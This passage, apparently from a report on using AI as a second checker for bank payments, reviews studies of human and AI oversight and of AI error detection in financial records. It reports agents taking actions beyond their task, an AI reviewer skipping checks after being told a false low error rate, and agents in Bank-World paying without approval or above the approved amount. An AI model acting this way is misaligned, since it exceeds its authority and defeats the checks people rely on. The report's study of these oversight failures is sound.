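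Better displays don't necessarily make human checkers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people check an AI agent's work. With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps, people missed small errors that had large effects. A new design that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions made people faster at finding errors and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. A bank could therefore be misled if it judged a new approval screen by asking its checkers whether they liked it.

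People also approve actions that they could have banned in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set rules for whether an agent could always take a kind of action, could never take it, or had to ask first. The agent then carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, 133 of which people had approved when it asked. No task in the test required the use of private data, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category and only 10 chose "never". A bank should use a fixed ban for any action it can foresee will never be legitimate, rather than rely on a checker to refuse it every time.

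How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often the AI errs. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the error rate below which checking costs more than it saves:

break-even error rate = *k* ÷ (*c* − *R*)

Here *k* is the average time it takes to find an error, *c* is the time lost when an error gets through, and *R* is the time it takes to fix one that the reviewer finds, all in minutes. If it takes 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to fix it and 600 to deal with it later, the break-even rate is about 0.85%. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who weighs these times correctly keeps looking until the chance of a remaining error falls to 0.85%, whether the AI's initial error rate was 2% or 30%. A more accurate AI then saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through until its own error rate drops below 0.85%.

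For the 250,000-dollar payment for the cash machines, the threshold is far lower. If staff time costs 50 dollars an hour, losing the whole sum is equivalent to 300,000 minutes of work, so checking is worthwhile unless the AI maker errs on fewer than about one payment in 60,000. The risk is that reviewers start to trust the AI long before it is that accurate. In the model, a reviewer who thinks the AI errs one-tenth as often as it does, but still does some checking, lets through ten times as many errors as one who estimates the error rate correctly.

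Lijo re-examines an experiment with business consultants that fits this pattern. The researchers chose a task that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, handled badly. Consultants without GPT-4 got the right answer 84.5% of the time and took 38 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 and some training in its use were right 60% of the time and took 26 minutes. Overtrust is one possible explanation, but Lijo notes that the consultants may just have had too little at stake to check carefully.

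*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human review can get harder as AI improves, because inspectors miss rare errors more often than common ones. Volume also matters. If AI lets a department prepare three times as many payments while its checkers' error rate halves, 50% more bad payments still get through.

### Missed errors and false alarms

A detection rate leaves out false alarms, which can outnumber the errors a checker catches. Suppose 1% of a bank's 10,000 payments are wrong. A checker that catches 95% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of good payments catches 95 errors and stops 198 good payments, so about a third of the payments it stops are wrong. If one payment in 1,000 were wrong instead, about one in 22 of the stopped payments would be wrong.

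A hypothetical clerk who catches 70% of the errors and wrongly rejects 0.2% of the good payments would catch 70 errors and stop about 20 good payments. The AI catches 25 more errors but raises 178 more false alarms, or about seven for each extra error caught. If staff can clear a false alarm for 20 dollars, the AI is the better checker as long as an average error costs more than about 140 dollars. If the false alarms delay house purchases or wages, the clerk may be better.

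Somebody also has to decide what to do with the payments the AI stops. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for American food benefits. It assumes, rather than measures, that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that staff correct 80% of those, which fixes only 64% of the detectable errors. When the simulation combines AI flags with ordinary review, flagged cases get no ordinary review afterwards. Failing to correct a flagged error therefore does more harm than failing to flag it, because ordinary review can still catch an unflagged error. The same could happen in arrangement D if staff get used to dismissing alerts.

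### How well AI systems find errors in financial records

Recent tests of AI on financial work cover company accounts, tax records and bookkeeping entries, and most are only loosely related to payments. None of the tests below had an AI system approve or reject a bank's payments, or compared one with human checkers on the same cases, and no such comparison appears to have been published.

In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) gave 14 language models the financial statements of large American companies and asked whether the numbers were consistent. Of the 105 sets of statements, 43 were clean and 62 contained one planted error.

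| Checker | Errors found | Clean statements wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 52% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, planted errors rounded | 79% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five others | 100% | 100% |

The seven models in the last row detected every error only because they flagged everything, so they were useless as checkers. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, was much better, but its score of 100% overstated its ability. Some planted errors stood out because they left decimals in statements that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded them, the model missed about a fifth.

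The 0% false alarm rate comes from only 43 clean statements, so the true rate could be as high as about 8%. At that rate, the checker would stop around 800 good payments in the example with 10,000.

Most false alarms came from mistaking a harmless difference for an error, not from bad arithmetic. GPT-4.1 added up the current assets listed for the technology company Cisco, got 18.2 billion dollars, and objected that the stated total was 35 billion. The statement left out several smaller categories, so there was no error. In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the difference it found was real but harmless. Panda's instructions gave every model a checklist of sums, which probably encouraged these false alarms, and other instructions might produce far fewer. Payments have harmless differences too, such as a discount or a partial delivery that makes an invoice smaller than the purchase order.

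Fixed rules had the opposite problem. With 15 rules, they never flagged a clean statement but missed almost half of the errors. When Panda doubled the number of rules, they caught every error but also flagged every clean statement.

An earlier test, *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025), found that models rarely flagged clean statements, but GPT-4 was only about 50% accurate on one of the error tasks. The two results suggest that a model's false alarm rate depends heavily on how the test presents the documents and what it asks, so a bank can't rely on a rate measured in someone else's test.

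In *Priced, not passed* (2026), a test on simulated Brazilian tax records, an AI agent raised 47 false alarms across 30 cases, compared with 2 for a set of fixed rules. Thirteen of the 47 cited harmless details that the testers had planted, such as a reworded invoice document. Having fewer false alarms doesn't by itself make the rules the better checker, because a program that never objected to anything had none.

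*AuditCopilot* (2025) reports that language models were about as good as older machine learning methods at finding unusual bookkeeping entries, and could also explain their choices. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) tested models on cases of companies that regulators had punished for misleading accounts, and found that even strong models had limited ability to connect the figures, the management's story and the type of fraud. This second test is closer to judging a forged invoice that comes with a plausible covering letter.

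*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) describes the closest test to routine office checking. A system checked about 7,000 fields from 200 applications, and 76% of its checks needed no human intervention. That figure includes mistakes a reviewer could recognise immediately, such as a misplaced digit, so it is not an accuracy rate. A bank's payment software would act on such a mistake unless a person was checking.

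#### An AI reviewer that trusted too much

Lijo also tested one AI system checking another's work, which resembles arrangement C. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote short briefs with nine figures from company filings, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed the briefs and could look up any figure in the original filing. The test counted each lookup as 3 minutes spent and each error that got through as 10 hours lost.

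When the reviewer could look up all nine figures, it caught every planted error. With three lookups it caught 48% of them, and with one it caught 32%. Lijo then let the reviewer decide how much to check in 40 briefs, 12 of which contained an error. When the reviewer knew the true error rate of 30%, it checked thoroughly and let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and let 9 of the 12 errors through.

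Skipping the check was a reasonable response to false information, not a result of tiredness or boredom. At the claimed 3% error rate, checking everything would have cost more than it saved under the prices Lijo had set. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

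A bank could make the same mistake by telling its AI checker that the maker is highly reliable, or by letting the maker say so in its explanation. It is safer to require important lookups, such as the account number, for every payment. An AI checker's overreliance on the maker resembles human complacency, but it is easier to fix because software can block an approval until the checker has done the lookups.

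When Lijo used the drafts without planted errors, the reviewer checked every line of 20 briefs and had nothing to correct. Writing and reviewing the briefs cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write them without review. The experiment was small, with one reviewer model and no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

#### When the maker ignores the checker

*Bank-World* (2026) tests AI agents as makers in simulated banking work. Some tasks required an agent to get approval for a particular amount before paying. Agents paid without approval or paid the wrong amount in 41 attempts. Gemini acted without approval 12 times, Opus 11 times and Sol 8 times. In one case, Gemini could see that a revised request was still pending but transferred $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650.

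Even a perfect checker can't stop a maker that sends a payment without waiting for the checker's decision. Whether the checker is a person or a program, the payment system itself has to compare each payment with the approval and refuse any payment that doesn't match.

#### Running both side by side

A bank could fill the gap in the evidence by running an AI checker alongside its human checkers for a few months, with no power to release payments. Both would check the same payments, including planted errors, without seeing each other's decisions. The bank could then compare how many errors each caught, how many good payments each stopped and which errors both missed. The human checkers shouldn't know which payments contain planted errors, and ideally not which weeks do, since people tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested.

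### What banks already do

In most documented uses of AI in banks, a person remains in charge of the decision. In the FSB's fraud-rule case, which is closest to arrangement B, an agent proposed rules and staff approved them. The agent was only one possible cause of the bank's lower fraud losses, so the drop doesn't measure how well either the agent or the staff performed.

The FSB also reports that banks use conventional AI in fraud detection, document processing and internal controls, but are more cautious about using it for core decisions in customer-facing business. It says payment companies report that AI has made customer identity checks faster and more accurate, and that operators of payment and settlement systems are exploring or introducing AI to look for unusual transactions and inconsistent data.

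| Use | Closest arrangement | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes fraud rules, staff approve them | B, for rules | Results reported by the bank |
| AI checks customers' identities | B or D if staff decide, otherwise neither | Firms report improvements, without figures |
| AI flags unusual transactions | D, if staff decide before release | Exploration or early use, no results |
| Citigroup automates manual processes and controls | Not specified | Statement of intent after the 81-trillion-dollar error |

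None of these descriptions involves an AI system giving the required second approval for a payment, as in A or C. Citigroup's statement doesn't mention AI, and the bank may simply mean more validation rules, which would have been enough to stop an $81 trillion credit.
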